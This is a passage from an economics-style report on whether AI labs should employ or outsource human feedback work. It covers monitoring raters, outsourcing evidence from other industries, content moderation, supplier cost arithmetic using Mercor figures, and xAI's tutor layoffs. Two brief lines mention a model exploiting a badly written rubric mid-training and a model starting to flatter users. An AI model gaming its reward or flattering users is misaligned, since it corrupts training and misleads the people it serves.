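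Ownership changes how tempting it is to break such a promise. Suppose a good batch of rubrics is worth 100 to the lab and a poor one 60, while the supplier could sell either elsewhere for 20. If the two sides haggled over each batch and split the difference, the prices would be 60 and 40. Now suppose the lab promises to pay 30 more for a good batch than for a poor one. An independent supplier could get 20 of that 30 by holding back the batch and haggling, so only 10 depends on trust. If the lab employs the writers, it already owns the batch and can refuse to pay the bonus, so all 30 depends on trust. In this example, the relationship has to be worth three times as much to make the promise credible when the lab is the employer.

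But Baker and colleagues find that integration protects the promise better when outside prices swing widely, because an independent supplier will then often be tempted to abandon the agreed price. An independent supplier also still has the incentive Hart and Moore described, to favour skills that other buyers value.

The comparison depends on who owns the finished work. A supplier that delivers work in batches can withhold a batch, but a contractor who types her answers directly into the lab's software has already handed them over. Like an employee, she can't withhold finished work, but she may not expect to stay as an employee would.

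### Which feedback a lab can check

All of this is easier when checking is cheap. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who either judges an item carefully or picks at random. The model can be used to calculate how many checks different kinds of work would need.

If only one of two answers to a maths problem is correct, a careful and competent rater will always pick it. A guesser has about a 3% chance of being right five times in a row, so five test questions are usually enough to identify one.

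Careful raters are hard to distinguish from guessers when the task is to choose the better of two essays. If 60% of careful readers prefer the first essay, a careful rater agrees with the majority 60% of the time and a guesser 50%. Telling them apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes roughly 270 such test questions. A careful rater who disagrees with the majority has also done nothing wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude that checking raters against experts works poorly for preferences, and they propose checking whether raters are consistent with themselves.

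They also compare ways of paying for results. With a pass-or-fail bonus and large samples, inspecting four times as many answers reduces the lab's loss from imperfect monitoring by slightly more than half. If pay rises steadily with the average score, the same extra inspection reduces the loss by about three-quarters.

A lab needs far fewer test questions if it chooses them well. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend "golden questions" that have a nearly certain answer and look like ordinary work. If 95% of careful readers agree on each one, 11 questions can do what took about 270 before. In an experiment on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, such questions revealed annotators' behavior better than traditional attention checks did. A lab can then write effort into a contract much more easily,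 by paying a bonus to anyone who passes.

But gold questions are easy because their answers are nearly certain. Passing them shows that a rater was paying attention, but is weak evidence of her judgment on close calls, which may be what the lab most needs. Coyne also points out that gold answers test whether a rater agrees with the designers who wrote them. If the lab wants to learn what the public thinks, paying raters to match those answers rewards them for guessing what the lab thinks.

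Rubrics are a stronger reason to think good feedback can be secured by contract. A lab cannot easily contract for "good legal advice", but once a lawyer has written down that a good answer should mention the expired break clause, almost anyone can check whether the model's answer does. The rubric replaces thousands of hard-to-verify judgments with one document and many simple checks.

Someone still has to judge the rubric. A reviewer can quickly confirm that the statutes exist, the points add up and the criteria are clear. Omissions are much harder to find, because a rubric that leaves out the break clause can look as tidy as one that includes it. To notice the gap, the reviewer has to work through the lease again, which may take nearly as long as writing the rubric did. Training a model on the rubric and seeing whether it improves doesn't settle whether the rubric is good either. Liu, Wang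 and colleagues describe the finished model's performance as an "aggregate, delayed, and noisy proxy" for any one person's effort.

The lab could hire a second lawyer to check the first one's work, but then it has to know whether the second was careful. At some point it has to rely on somebody whose work it does not fully check, and that person should have a lot to lose. An employee with good prospects does, and so does a contractor who has worked with the lab for years and expects to continue.

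The table below ranks the jobs by how easily a lab could check them. The ratings are inferences from what each job involves.

| Job | Cheap to check | Mostly on trust | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths answers | Whether the verdict is correct | Very little | High |
| Reviewing conversations | Whether the reviewer applied explicit rules | Judgments of tone | Medium to high |
| Red-teaming | Whether a reported attack works | How hard the tester looked before finding nothing | Medium |
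| Writing demonstrations | Factual errors, house style | Whether a much better answer was possible | Medium |
| Comparing essays | Whether the rater was paying attention | Judgment on close calls | Low to medium |
| Writing rubrics for legal advice | Citations, arithmetic, clear wording | Missing criteria, sensible weights | Low |
| Auditing raters | Agreement with the lab's staff on a few cases | Judgment on everything else | Low |

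Ranking the tasks by how specific they are to one lab would give a different order. Auditing looks like a job for long-serving staff under either ranking. Comparing essays requires little knowledge of any particular lab, so the lab could easily replace its supplier, but it might not know when to do so. Red-teaming can require much knowledge of one unreleased model, yet the lab can confirm a successful attack by repeating it. The lab could therefore pay outsiders for each confirmed attack, although that would encourage them to collect easy ones and give up early on the rare attacks that take weeks to find.

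## What happened when other industries made this choice

If dependence and hard-to-check quality determine who should do a job, firms in other industries should employ people for work that involves a lot of either and buy the rest. Economists have tested this in industries from car parts to clinical trials and found that firms mostly do so. It is harder to establish whether the firms were right, because their choices show only what managers believed. To learn whether employees did better work, researchers have to estimate how a supplier would have done on the same tasks.

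### Which work firms keep inside

Monteverde and Teece (1982), in *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry*, ran one of the earliest tests of this choice, using 133 components at General Motors and Ford. They used a probit model, which estimates how each characteristic of a part changes the probability that the company makes it. The more engineering effort a part took to design, the more likely the company was to make it in house. They attribute this to what people learn while developing a part, which a new supplier would have to learn again.

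The nearest equivalent in feedback work to engineering a car part is developing grading standards. On this evidence, a lab would develop the standards itself and buy the routine grading. But parts that take a lot of engineering are usually also complicated, which makes them hard to describe in a contract, and the car study can't fully separate the effect of engineering effort from that of complexity.

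Salespeople are a closer comparison because, like raters, they need little equipment and often work unobserved. In *The Salesperson as Outside Agent or Employee*, Anderson (1985) studied how 13 makers of electronic components chose between employing salespeople and using independent representatives in 159 sales districts in the United States. Anderson and Schmittlein (1984) studied the same industry in *Integration of the Sales Force* and found that firms were more likely to employ salespeople where the job required more specialised knowledge of the company and where individual performance was harder to evaluate.

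Holmstrom and Milgrom emphasised the finding on evaluation, which is also the more useful one for a lab. Sales are easy to count, but when several people contribute to one sale, it is hard to tell who earned it. A lab has the same difficulty when a model improves after training on thousands of rubrics from hundreds of people.

*Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (Lafontaine and Slade, 2007) reviews 25 years of such studies. It lists seven that tested whether specialised human know-how makes firms more likely to do work themselves. Six found a statistically significant effect in that direction, in industries including shipbuilding, clothing and car parts. In the seventh, frequent changes in fashion made shoe manufacturers less likely to own shops.

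Lafontaine and Slade call the weight of this evidence "overwhelming", but they describe several weaknesses. Researchers often measured specificity by asking managers to rate it. Few tested whether specificity matters more when contracts are incomplete, although the theory depends on that combination. The results are so consistent that they wonder whether papers that confirmed the theory were easier to publish.

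Their survey includes a lot of evidence that points the other way. Franchise chains own some outlets and leave others to independent franchisees. The more an outlet's success depends on the effort of the person running it, the more likely the chain is to use a franchisee. British manufacturers were also less likely to integrate with suppliers that did a lot of research. Both findings fit the property-rights argument that people invest more when they own the business.

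Franchisees' initiative may not be a good reason for a lab to keep its specialists independent. A franchisee keeps most of the profit from her outlet, so she earns more from good work even if the chain never finds out about it. A lab can't pay a lawyer this way, because nobody can calculate the profit from one lawyer's rubrics. An independent lawyer on an hourly rate has neither a franchisee's stake in the result nor an employee's prospects of promotion.

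### How drug companies divide clinical trials

Running a clinical trial has more in common with feedback work than making car parts does. A drug company has to gather judgments from many doctors at many sites and make sure they are accurate. Clinical monitors check these judgments and keep the trial moving. Some monitors work for the drug company and others for a contract research organisation (CRO), an outside firm that runs trials for several companies. *Capturing Knowledge within and across Firm Boundaries* (Azoulay, 2004) covers 6,826 trials that 53 companies sponsored between 1995 and 1999. Azoulay also interviewed staff at six drug and biotechnology companies and seven CROs.

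Azoulay divides a monitor's job into producing data, for instance by checking that a doctor's forms match the patient's chart, and producing knowledge, which often means noticing a problem that nobody had thought to ask about. In one trial of a drug for pulmonary hypertension, for example, enrolment was very slow. The monitors noticed that private clinics lagged far behind academic hospitals and worked out why. Patients needed a lung biopsy to qualify, which the hospitals could analyse the same day but the clinics had to send to a laboratory. The company replaced the biopsy with a specialised X-ray, and enrolment improved.

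CRO employees had little reason to look for such things. Their bonuses and promotions depended heavily on measures such as how many forms they checked and how fast they resolved errors, and their clients often wrote penalties for late data into the contract. One manager who oversaw suppliers told Azoulay, "Anything beyond the contract you do not get." Drug companies relied more on managers' opinions when judging their own monitors.

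Drug companies tended to outsource the trials that required the least new knowledge. Azoulay could not observe this requirement directly, so he used the share of a trial's doctors who worked at academic medical centres. He reasoned that companies recruit academics when they want to learn something, and commercial clinics when they mainly want clean data. The estimated probability of outsourcing fell from 17.3% at the average academic share of about 61% to 14.0% at a share of 100%. That is a drop of nearly a fifth, but companies kept most trials in house, whether academic or not.

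The raw figures differ more between kinds of trial. The categories below overlap, because the last row includes trials at every stage.

| Kind of trial | Share outsourced |
|---|---|
| First safety trials (Phase I) of cancer drugs | 9.4% |
| Trials of whether a drug works at all (Phase II) | 13.9% |
| Large trials of effectiveness (Phase III) | 14.8% |
| Trials after approval (Phase IV) | 20.4% |
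| Phase I trials of other drugs | 26.3% |
| All trials for pain, anaesthesia, and muscle and bone conditions | 32.9% |

The apparent inconsistency in Phase I comes from the different kinds of trials it includes. Cancer drugs are usually so toxic that researchers first test them on patients instead of healthy volunteers, and these trials are scientifically demanding. Phase I trials of other drugs include many routine ones, such as tests of whether the body absorbs two versions of a drug equally well.

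A company with a strong scientific culture might both prefer academic doctors and look down on CROs, which would produce the same pattern for a different reason. Azoulay therefore compared trials within the same company, then trials of the same drug, and the relationship held both times. Once he compared trials within companies, unexpected changes in workload no longer predicted outsourcing, although managers often say they use CROs because their workloads are uneven. Workload may still affect how much a company outsources in total, which his comparison of individual trials was less suited to detect.

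Companies sometimes recruit academics for their prestige, for example to persuade other doctors to prescribe an approved drug. Azoulay also tested whether the academic share predicts outsourcing less well in those cases, as he expected it would, but his estimates were too imprecise to tell.

The interviews also revealed that CROs promised experienced teams and then sent beginners. Contracts did not prevent this, because neither the client nor a court could tell whether the experienced people had resigned or the CRO had moved them to another client. Azoulay defines outsourcing in this industry as giving up the right to decide who works on which project. By that definition, an AI lab that contracts directly with named specialists has outsourced less than one that takes whoever a marketplace sends.

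Some of the six feedback jobs fall on both sides of this distinction. Someone who checks whether a chatbot followed its instructions in a conversation is mostly producing data, but she may also be the first to notice that the model has started flattering its users. If her employer is a supplier paid only for completed reviews, it has little reason to give her time to report this. A lab could ask for such reports in the contract, but then it would have to decide which ones were worth paying for.

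A drug company could have used both systems for its own employees, with strong bonuses for data staff and broader evaluation for everyone else. Managers told Azoulay they feared that people with the same job description would resent being on different terms, and that courts might not allow the arrangement. A lab that employed both routine graders and auditors could expect similar complaints.

Azoulay's data record which trials companies outsourced. They do not reveal whether the outsourced trials were worse.

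### Why a simple comparison of results can mislead

Suppose a lab compares the error rates of its employees and its supplier and finds 12% for employees and 8% for the supplier. Outsourcing appears better. But suppose the lab gave its employees most of the difficult tasks, as a drug company would:

| | Errors on hard tasks | Errors on easy tasks | Share of tasks that are hard | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
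| Employees | 14% | 4% | 80% | 12% |
| Supplier | 20% | 5% | 20% | 8% |

The employees are better at both kinds of task but look worse overall. This selection problem arises because firms do not choose at random which work to keep in house, so the work they keep differs from the work they send out, and that difference may itself affect the results. The bias can also favour employees if firms keep the work they are already good at.

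Other changes sometimes coincide with a change in ownership. Lafontaine and Slade give the example of petrol stations, which often switch from full service to self-service when the oil company takes them over from an independent dealer. Anyone who compared a station's costs before and after might credit the new ownership with savings that came from customers filling their own tanks.

Researchers can reduce the problem by tracking the same work over time and comparing it with similar work whose arrangement did not change. If a lab moves its legal rubrics in house and serious omissions fall from 20% to 12%, the improvement is 8 points. If serious omissions in its medical rubrics, which stayed with a supplier, fell from 19% to 15% over the same months, better tools or instructions probably account for 4 of those points, and the move for the other 4. This method, called difference-in-differences,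 assumes that the two kinds of rubric would have improved equally without the move. It fails if the lab moved the legal work because it had just hired an excellent legal editor.

Changes that firms did not choose provide even better evidence. Some American local authorities forced oil companies to stop operating their own petrol stations, and according to Lafontaine and Slade, such rules typically led to higher prices and worse service. This evidence is still imperfect, because officials may have acted where they already saw a problem. Nobody has forced a lab to change how it hires raters, but a lab could create the same kind of evidence by randomly assigning tasks to employees or a supplier.

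### Whether work improved when firms did it themselves

Some of the most relevant evidence on results comes from luxury cars. In *How Does Outsourcing Affect Performance Dynamics?*, Novak and Stern (2008) tracked how systems such as brakes and steering performed over each model's life. Outsourced systems performed better at first, but systems built in-house improved more afterwards. Novak and Stern attribute the early advantage to outside suppliers' access to the latest technology and to contracts that reward meeting the specification at launch. They attribute the later improvement to in-house teams being easier to redirect when customers complain and keeping what they learn.

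Novak and Stern measured how much each system improved, so their results don't reflect anything that made a system consistently good or bad. They could less easily rule out that manufacturers kept in house the systems they expected to improve.

A lab entering an unfamiliar field, such as accounting, might see the same pattern. A marketplace can find accountants within days, and a new internal team would probably do worse at first. But the in-house advantage takes time to appear, and an AI model may be out of date in months, while a car model stays on sale for years. The comparison favours employees only if what they learn from one model helps with the next. Knowing how to write criteria that a grading model will not misread is likely to help, but a list of one model's mistakes is less likely to.

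Airlines face much shorter deadlines. Large American carriers use regional airlines to operate some of their flights. They own some of these partners and contract with others. In *Does Vertical Integration Affect Firm Performance?* (2010), Forbes and Lederman compared large carriers at the same airport on the same day. Carriers that owned their regional partner had less delay and fewer cancellations on their own flights, and their advantage was larger in bad weather and when the airport was congested.

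The comparison accounts for bad weather, an obvious part of the selection problem, because a storm affects every carrier at the airport. An earlier study by Forbes and Lederman, which Lafontaine and Slade include in their survey, found that carriers were more likely to own partners on routes that had bad weather or connected to a major hub. If carriers choose ownership where operations are most difficult, any remaining selection probably makes owners look worse than they are.

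Forbes and Lederman think that owning its regional partner helps a carrier adapt during the day. When a storm limits landings, the carrier may want a small regional flight to wait so that a large one full of connecting passengers can go first. An independent partner has its own costs to consider, and a contract cannot list every such case. Labs have similar emergencies, such as when engineers find halfway through a training run that the model is exploiting a badly written rubric and need the writers to fix it immediately. This is a stronger reason to avoid a supplier that delivers finished batches than to avoid hourly contractors the lab supervises itself.

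Evidence from American manufacturing suggests that companies often own suppliers for reasons other than securing parts, because little of what those suppliers make goes to the company's other plants. Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson (2014), in *Vertical Integration and Input Flows*, found that about half of the plants that could supply another plant in the same firm reported sending it nothing. They had to infer from destinations which shipments were internal, so they also tried broader definitions. Even when they counted deliveries to the other plant's county rather than just its postal area, which must have included some sales to other companies, the median plant shipped only 7.2% of its output internally.

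They propose that these firms mainly move knowledge internally, such as management methods and customer relationships. They found that after a takeover, the acquired plant began to make products the buyer already made and serve places the buyer already served. This evidence is indirect, because nobody observed the knowledge itself, and it concerns factories, not people writing rubrics. But it suggests that a lab should not judge an internal team only by the cost of the rubrics it delivers. A trainer may contribute more in an hour explaining to a researcher why a model's medical answers are dangerous than in a day of grading. The lab could arrange the same conversation with a contractor, but not through a marketplace that hides the client's name from its workers, as Mercor did on Katya's project.

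### What happened when monitoring became cheaper

The spread of on-board computers in American trucking in the late 1980s and 1990s improved monitoring but did not simply lead to more outsourcing. Better monitoring might be expected to encourage outsourcing, since a buyer who can check the work can write a better contract.

Before trip recorders, a trucking company could not easily tell how a driver treated its truck on a long journey. He might drive too fast and then take a long break. A driver who owned the truck paid for the fuel and repairs himself, so he had reason to be careful. Trip recorders showed companies how fast a driver went and how long the engine idled. Baker and Hubbard (2004) found in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* that where recorders spread, fewer drivers owned their trucks. The effect was strongest on long hauls, where a driver has the most opportunity to drive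 badly. Company drivers with recorders also drove better than those without.

An earlier paper by Baker and Hubbard, *Make versus Buy in Trucking* (2003), looked at how on-board computers affected whether manufacturers and retailers used their own fleets or hired a haulage company. Features that recorded how someone drove led firms to use their own fleets more. A firm's own drivers often have other duties, such as dealing with customers, and the recorders let the firm give them those duties without losing control of how they drove. Features that located trucks and sent messages in real time led firms to hire haulage companies more, because a company serving many customers could use them to find loads for empty trucks.

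Firms may buy recorders because they already have many employees to watch, so comparing firms with and without recorders would not prove much. Baker and Hubbard instead grouped similar hauls and compared how ownership changed in each group as adoption grew. This accounts for lasting differences between, say, carrying milk and carrying timber, but not for a change in the milk business that affected both ownership and the demand for recorders.

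Feedback work has equivalents of both features. Golden questions and logs of how long someone spent reading an answer resemble a trip recorder in giving evidence of how a person works. With that evidence, a lab could more easily employ graders on a flat wage and also ask them to report odd behaviour or help write guidelines. Software that finds an available cardiologist within an hour resembles the truck-locating system and favours a marketplace with many clients. Better technology could therefore lead labs to hire more people for some jobs and outsource more of others, as it did with trucks.

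The comparison breaks down for rubrics, because the hours a lawyer logs are poor evidence of whether she thought of the right criteria.

### What happened when the contract left out quality

English hospitals have used both employed and outsourced cleaners for decades, so their records offer a rare chance to compare both cost and quality. *Outsourcing Cleaning Services Increases MRSA Incidence* (Toffolutti, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) compared 126 hospital trusts between 2010 and 2014. MRSA is a bacterium that resists many antibiotics and can spread on dirty surfaces. Trusts that outsourced cleaning had about 2.3 cases per 100,000 days that patients spent in a bed, compared with about 1.5 in trusts that employed their own cleaners.

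The trusts that outsourced also spent less on cleaning and had fewer cleaners per bed, and their patients thought the wards were less clean. This makes it more plausible that the contracts contributed to the infections. A separate study, *Cheap and Dirty* (Elkomy, Cookson and Jones, 2019), also found that private cleaners cost English hospitals less and left them dirtier. But the trusts in the MRSA study were not assigned to outsource at random. A hospital under financial pressure might outsource its cleaning and also cut nursing, and the nursing cuts alone would raise infections. A comparison of this kind therefore cannot prove the causal claim in the study's title.

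Even if outsourcing caused the whole difference, that would be less than one extra infection per 100,000 bed-days, which no ward manager could detect in her own ward. A lab has the same difficulty detecting the harm when a supplier quietly removes a second reader. The saving is immediate, but the damage may appear months later as slightly worse answers spread across millions of conversations.

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny built their theory of cost cutting around private prisons, where the evidence is mixed. In *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism*, Mukherjee (2021) studied Mississippi. Because states choose whom to send to private prisons, Mukherjee used changes in prison capacity, which made a prisoner's placement depend partly on when beds became available. Prisoners in private prisons served about 90 days more. They also received more conduct violations,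 which can delay release. The cost of the extra days cancelled about half of what the state saved by using contractors, but Mukherjee found no clear change in how many people reoffended.

In *The Effectiveness of Juvenile Correctional Facilities*, Bayer and Pozen (2005) compared institutions for young offenders in Florida. They found that offenders released from institutions run by for-profit companies reoffended more, but that these institutions cost the state less.

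The Mississippi result is a warning about what a contract rewards as well as what it leaves out. The state paid for each occupied bed each day, so the prison company had no reason to speed up releases. A marketplace that earns a margin on every hour of expert time similarly has little reason to finish a project early. A lab can set a budget for each project, but a tight budget brings back the incentive to skim.

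### Content moderation, the closest precedent

Social media platforms have already faced almost the same choice. Like labs, they need thousands of people to judge text and images against long guidelines that change often. They have also used some of the same suppliers. Sama, an outsourcing firm with offices in Nairobi, moderated posts for Facebook and labelled harmful text for OpenAI.

*Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, a 2020 report by Barrett of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called on the platforms to stop outsourcing content moderation, employ moderators directly with proper salaries and benefits, and double their number. About 15,000 people were then moderating content for Facebook, most of them employed by other companies. Barrett argued that outsourcing let executives treat an essential part of the business as a side issue, so moderators received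 too little support and the companies gave too little attention to the quality of their decisions. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said that reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, which implied about 300,000 mistakes a day among the roughly 3 million items to review.

An error rate of one in ten is a reason to improve moderation, but it does not show that employees would make fewer mistakes. Barrett relied on interviews and earlier reporting, and did not compare how employed and contracted moderators judged the same posts. Some posts are hard for anyone to classify, and doubling the number of moderators would give each one more time, whether they were employees or contractors.

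Facebook had defended its arrangement by saying that a mix of employees, contractors and partner companies let it cover every time zone and more than 50 languages. Language coverage is a good reason to use suppliers, particularly when a crisis in one country suddenly requires more speakers of its language, but it is a weaker reason to outsource steady work in English.

During the pandemic, Facebook briefly moved some of its most sensitive moderation work, such as reviewing posts about suicide and self-harm, from contractors to its own full-time employees. It had sent the contractors home in March 2020, and most could not safely review private or disturbing material there. The company did not bring moderation in house more generally. By 2021 it was paying one supplier, the consulting firm Accenture, at least $500 million a year, according to the *New York Times*.

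X, formerly Twitter, moved slightly toward Barrett's position. In January 2024 it announced plans to hire about 100 full-time moderators in Austin, Texas, to work mainly on child sexual exploitation. That fits the pattern in clinical trials, where companies kept the most sensitive and demanding projects in house, but 100 people is a small team for a platform of X's size.

Elsewhere, platforms remained free to move or cut moderation work. In 2025 Meta ended a contract with Telus, which then cut about 2,000 jobs at its Barcelona site. Meta said it had moved the work to other locations. TikTok had employed many moderators directly, but that same year it planned to cut about 150 of them in Berlin and several hundred in London. Unions objected that software and outside contractors would replace them. By then, TikTok was removing most prohibited videos automatically.

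The platforms' choices are weaker evidence about what labs should do than the similarity of the work suggests. Moderation is largely a cost to a platform, which can reverse a mistaken removal if the user appeals. Feedback shapes the product a lab sells, and a mistaken judgment that enters training can affect every later answer. Labs therefore have more to gain from careful work than platforms did. Like platforms, though, they are tempted to treat the workers as temporary, because software is taking over part of the grading. TikTok's Berlin moderators were employees, but that did not give them long-term job security, which careful work partly depends on.

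## Comparing the cost of employees and suppliers

A lab that buys feedback work pays the supplier's margin on every hour. If it employs the trainers itself, it avoids the margin but has to pay them even when it has nothing for them to do. Which arrangement is cheaper depends mainly on how steadily the lab can keep trainers busy.

### The cost of a useful hour

Suppose a specialist earns w dollars an hour whoever engages her.

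- A supplier that keeps a share m of its revenue charges the lab w / (1 − m).
- An employee costs the lab w(1 + b) / u for each useful hour. Here b is benefits and overhead as a share of pay, and u is utilisation, the share of paid hours in which she has useful work.

Employing her is cheaper when u is above (1 + b)(1 − m).

Mercor's accounts give a rough idea of a supplier's margin. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* put the company's gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, with about 91% of it coming from companies that build AI models. Growth was fastest at the end of that period, and Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reports that annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June. 茄子 (2026), summarising The Information's reporting in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*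 ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic"), adds that about two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors. Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

If benefits and overhead add 30%, a specialist who earns $100 an hour costs her employer $130 for each paid hour. A supplier that pays her the same wage charges $137 an hour at a 27% margin and $149 at 33%. Employing her is therefore cheaper only if she has work for more than 95% of her paid hours at the lower margin, or 87% at the higher one. In a 40-hour week, that allows about two idle hours or five. She could easily be idle for longer than that in a week when the researchers are still deciding what they want graded.

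Mercor pays for recruiters, managers and software out of its gross margin, and a lab that employed its own specialists would need these too. If these costs raised b to 50%, an employee who was never idle would cost $150 an hour, slightly more than the supplier. The margin is also an upper limit on what labs could save. Model developers paid Mercor about $560 million in the first half of 2026. Together they could have saved at most a third of that, about $185 million, and only if recruiting, management and software had cost them nothing.

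A lab might do parts of the job more cheaply. Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, and a lab can run its own models at cost. Mercor's network of experts would be harder to replace. Foody puts the network at more than five million people, but Mercor had some 30,000 contractors in August, so most of the network is presumably people it could call on at short notice.

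### How many specialists to employ

A lab can use both employees and a supplier. Suppose it needs at least 200 specialists and at most 1,000, and every number in between is equally likely. The first 200 employees would always be busy. Beyond that, employee number n has work only when demand is at least n, which happens (1,000 − n) / 800 of the time. At a 33% margin, the lab should hire until this share falls to 87%, at about 300 people, and buy the rest of the work from the supplier.

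| Employees | Average utilisation | How often the last one hired has work | Total cost per hour | Compared with buying everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | n/a | $89,600 | n/a |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | $85,700 | 4% cheaper |
| 300 | 98% | 88% | $84,700 | 5% cheaper |
| 600 | 83% | 50% | $92,900 | 4% dearer |
| 1,000 | 60% | 0% | $130,000 | 45% dearer |

The total cost includes both employees and purchased hours, with demand averaging 600 specialists. Hiring 600 people to match that average costs more than employing nobody and purchasing all the hours.

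Each further hire is idle more often than the last, so a lab that relies on average utilisation can also easily overhire. With 300 employees, the average is 98%, well above 87%, and a manager might conclude that there is room for more. By the time the average has fallen to 87%, the lab has about 530 employees and the idle time has used up the entire saving.

The best mix saves about $10 million a year on a bill of $179 million, assuming a 2,000-hour working year. The lab would get about four-fifths of this from the first 200 employees, whose work does not depend on a forecast. A lab that is unsure about future demand therefore loses little by employing only the people it is certain to need. A modest difference in the quality of the work could also outweigh the saving.

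### What changes the answer

The table below changes one assumption at a time, starting from the example with a 33% margin.

| Assumption | Utilisation needed | Best number of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 87% | 300 |
| Supplier's margin is 27% | 95% | 240 |
| Supplier's margin is 46% | 70% | 440 |
| Supplier's margin is 56% | 57% | 540 |
| Benefits and overhead are 50% | Over 100% | None |
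| Employees accept 10% less per hour than contractors | 78% | 370 |
| Employees earn 10% more per hour than contractors | 96% | 230 |
| Recruiting each employee costs $10,000, and she stays for 1,800 paid hours | 91% | 270 |
| The same, but she stays for 900 paid hours | 95% | 240 |

The 46% and 56% margins reported by 茄子 are Mercor's own forecasts for 2027 and 2030. They would greatly strengthen the case for employment if labs had to pay them. But Mercor was raising money at the time, which is a reason to expect optimistic forecasts, and it attributes the rise partly to changes in what it sells. By 2028 it expects to earn more from start-ups and large corporations than from model developers, so its average margin could rise without labs paying more for an hour of a specialist's time. Large labs may already pay less than the average. The hourly price also leaves out other risks of using a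 supplier, such as security breaches. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) mentions one that lost Mercor its work with Meta.

If an employee and a contractor earn the same, w appears in both formulas and cancels out, so a lab needs the same utilisation from a copywriter on $45 an hour as from a lawyer on $400. Pay does matter when recruiting has a fixed cost, because the saving on each hour is proportional to pay. At a 33% margin, a fully busy employee saves the lab about 19% of her hourly pay. To recover $10,000 of recruiting costs, the lab would have to keep the copywriter busy for about 1,150 hours, a specialist on $100 an hour for about 520 and the lawyer for about 130. However, the lawyer may cost more to recruit, and may not want to leave her practice for a full-time job grading model outputs.

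A difference in pay between employees and contractors matters more. Some people will accept a lower hourly rate in return for steady work, but a company that pays its engineers extremely well may struggle to keep its trainers on ordinary wages. In this example, the saving would disappear if employees cost 15% more per hour than contractors, even if they were never idle. Using French administrative data, the economists Bilal and Lhuillier found that more productive firms were more likely to outsource, as their theory predicts for firms that would otherwise have to pay higher wages. They also found that outsourced workers earned less. Part of what a lab saves by using a supplier may therefore come from paying the workers less, and the lab would lose that part by hiring them.

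The 300 employees in the example can also do one another's work. Suppose instead that the lab needs specialists in 20 fields, and that each field needs between 10 and 50 people, again with every number equally likely. Even if the total stays close to 600, the lab should employ only about 15 people in each field, or 300 in all, because an idle oncologist cannot fill in for a tax accountant. If every employee could work in every field, the lab could safely employ nearly 600. Generalists are easier to keep busy, and this saving does not show up in their hourly rate.

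How long demand stays high matters as well as how much it varies. If a lab needs 200 people for three months of the year and 1,000 for the other nine, the additional 800 would be busy 75% of the time if it employed them all year. If suppliers charge a 33% margin, that is not enough to justify employing them, so the lab should employ only 200 people. If the margin is 46%, it should employ all 1,000.

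### Why other firms contract out

A supplier's lower costs can come from lower wages, from filling one customer's slack periods with another's work, or from spreading the cost of specialised skills over many customers. Abraham and Taylor (1996), in *Firms' Use of Outside Contractors*, tested all three with data on individual workplaces and found that each helps explain why firms contract out. Their data came from American manufacturers in 1986 and 1987, and the explanations applied to different services. Bartel, Lach and Sicherman (2005), in *Outsourcing and Technological Change*, summarise the results:

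| Reason for contracting out | Services where the data supported it |
|---|---|
| Lower wages and benefits | Cleaning |
| Flexibility when demand is volatile | Accounting |
| Economies of scale in specialised services | Machine maintenance, engineering and drafting, accounting, computer services |

Abraham and Taylor concluded that outsourcing had grown mainly because specialised suppliers had become better at these services than a firm's own staff. On that evidence, fluctuating demand is only part of the reason to buy feedback work. A lab with steady demand might still buy from a marketplace that is better at finding and testing experts.

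Managers put more emphasis on fluctuations in staffing needs. In a 1996 survey by the economist Susan Houseman, which Bartel and colleagues also describe, employers most often said they used temporary and other flexible staff because of changing workloads or absences. The drug-company managers in Azoulay's study said much the same, although workload did not predict which trials they outsourced.

Bartel and colleagues argue that faster technological change favours outsourcing. In their model, anyone who provides a service pays a fixed cost each time the technology changes. A firm that does the work itself bears the whole cost, while a supplier can spread it over many customers, so the supplier's advantage grows when changes are more frequent. Better technology alone does not favour outsourcing in the model, because it makes in-house work cheaper too.

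This could matter a great deal for labs, which have moved from rankings to rubrics to simulated environments in a few years. Suppose that each new kind of task requires $2 million of software and training, and that a lab's own team works 600,000 hours a year. If a new kind of task arrives every two years, this adds about $1.70 to the cost of each hour. If one arrives every six months, it adds $6.70, which is a third of the $19 that the lab saves on each hour of a fully busy $100 specialist. A supplier with five similar customers could charge each of them a fifth as much for the software and training. Bartel and colleagues did not test this prediction about speed directly, but their data support a related one, that industries which rely more on information technology buy more of their computer-based services from outside.

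They also cite an employer survey in which 31% of the businesses that had brought contracted work back in house did so because contractors could not maintain quality.

### What happened at xAI

The cost calculation assumes that a lab keeps its employees when it has little work for them. It could instead dismiss them, as xAI, the main example of a lab that employs a large team, has done.

xAI built the team quickly. According to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, it added about 700 people between February and September 2025, for a total of 1,500. On Thursday, 11 September, the company had the tutors take tests in subjects such as coding, finance and medicine. On the Friday night it dismissed at least 500 of them, telling them by email that it no longer needed most of its generalists. It also announced that it would "immediately surge" its team of specialists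 to ten times its size.

Business Insider's *Inside xAI's tumultuous month* describes what followed. On the Monday the team's new head, Diego Pasini, told the remaining staff that the cuts were over, that they would get a 10% raise and that the team would grow tenfold. A few hours later xAI dismissed more than a hundred others. The number of people on its internal messaging system, Slack, fell from more than 1,500 to about 900 in four days. Its advertised pay rose from $35–65 an hour to $45–100 as it looked for specialists.

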